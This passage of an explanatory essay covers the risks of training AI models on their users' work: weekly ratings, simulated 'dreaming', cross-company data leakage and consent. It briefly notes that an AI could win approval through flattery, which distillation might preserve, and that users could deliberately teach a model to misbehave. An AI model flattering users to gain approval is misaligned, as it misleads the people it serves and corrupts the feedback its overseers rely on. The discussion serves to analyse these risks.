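A good rating for the whole week also doesn't distinguish sound work from work with errors the user missed. If the AI won approval partly through flattery, distillation could preserve the flattery too. A developer would need other checks, such as whether a project still worked months later, and those would bring back the delay the weekly rating was supposed to avoid.

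Patel also suggests "dreaming", in which the model builds a simulation of its workplace and practices there. He points to EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of simulated games for each step it takes in a real Atari game. As a result, it probably beats a human novice at an unfamiliar game after two hours of play. He calls the idea speculative, since a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game. The simulation would also have to include colleagues and customers, who would have the same faults as other simulated users.

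Training one model on every user's work gives it a large pool of data, but the model may reveal one company's information to another. Training a separate model for each company would reduce this risk but leave each model with much less data. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations could leak private information. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent, and protection against users who deliberately teach a model to misbehave.

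WildChat's users received free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. Consent is harder to obtain when an organization uses the model. A shop can agree to let a developer train on its records, but those records include messages from customers who may not know their messages are being used for training.
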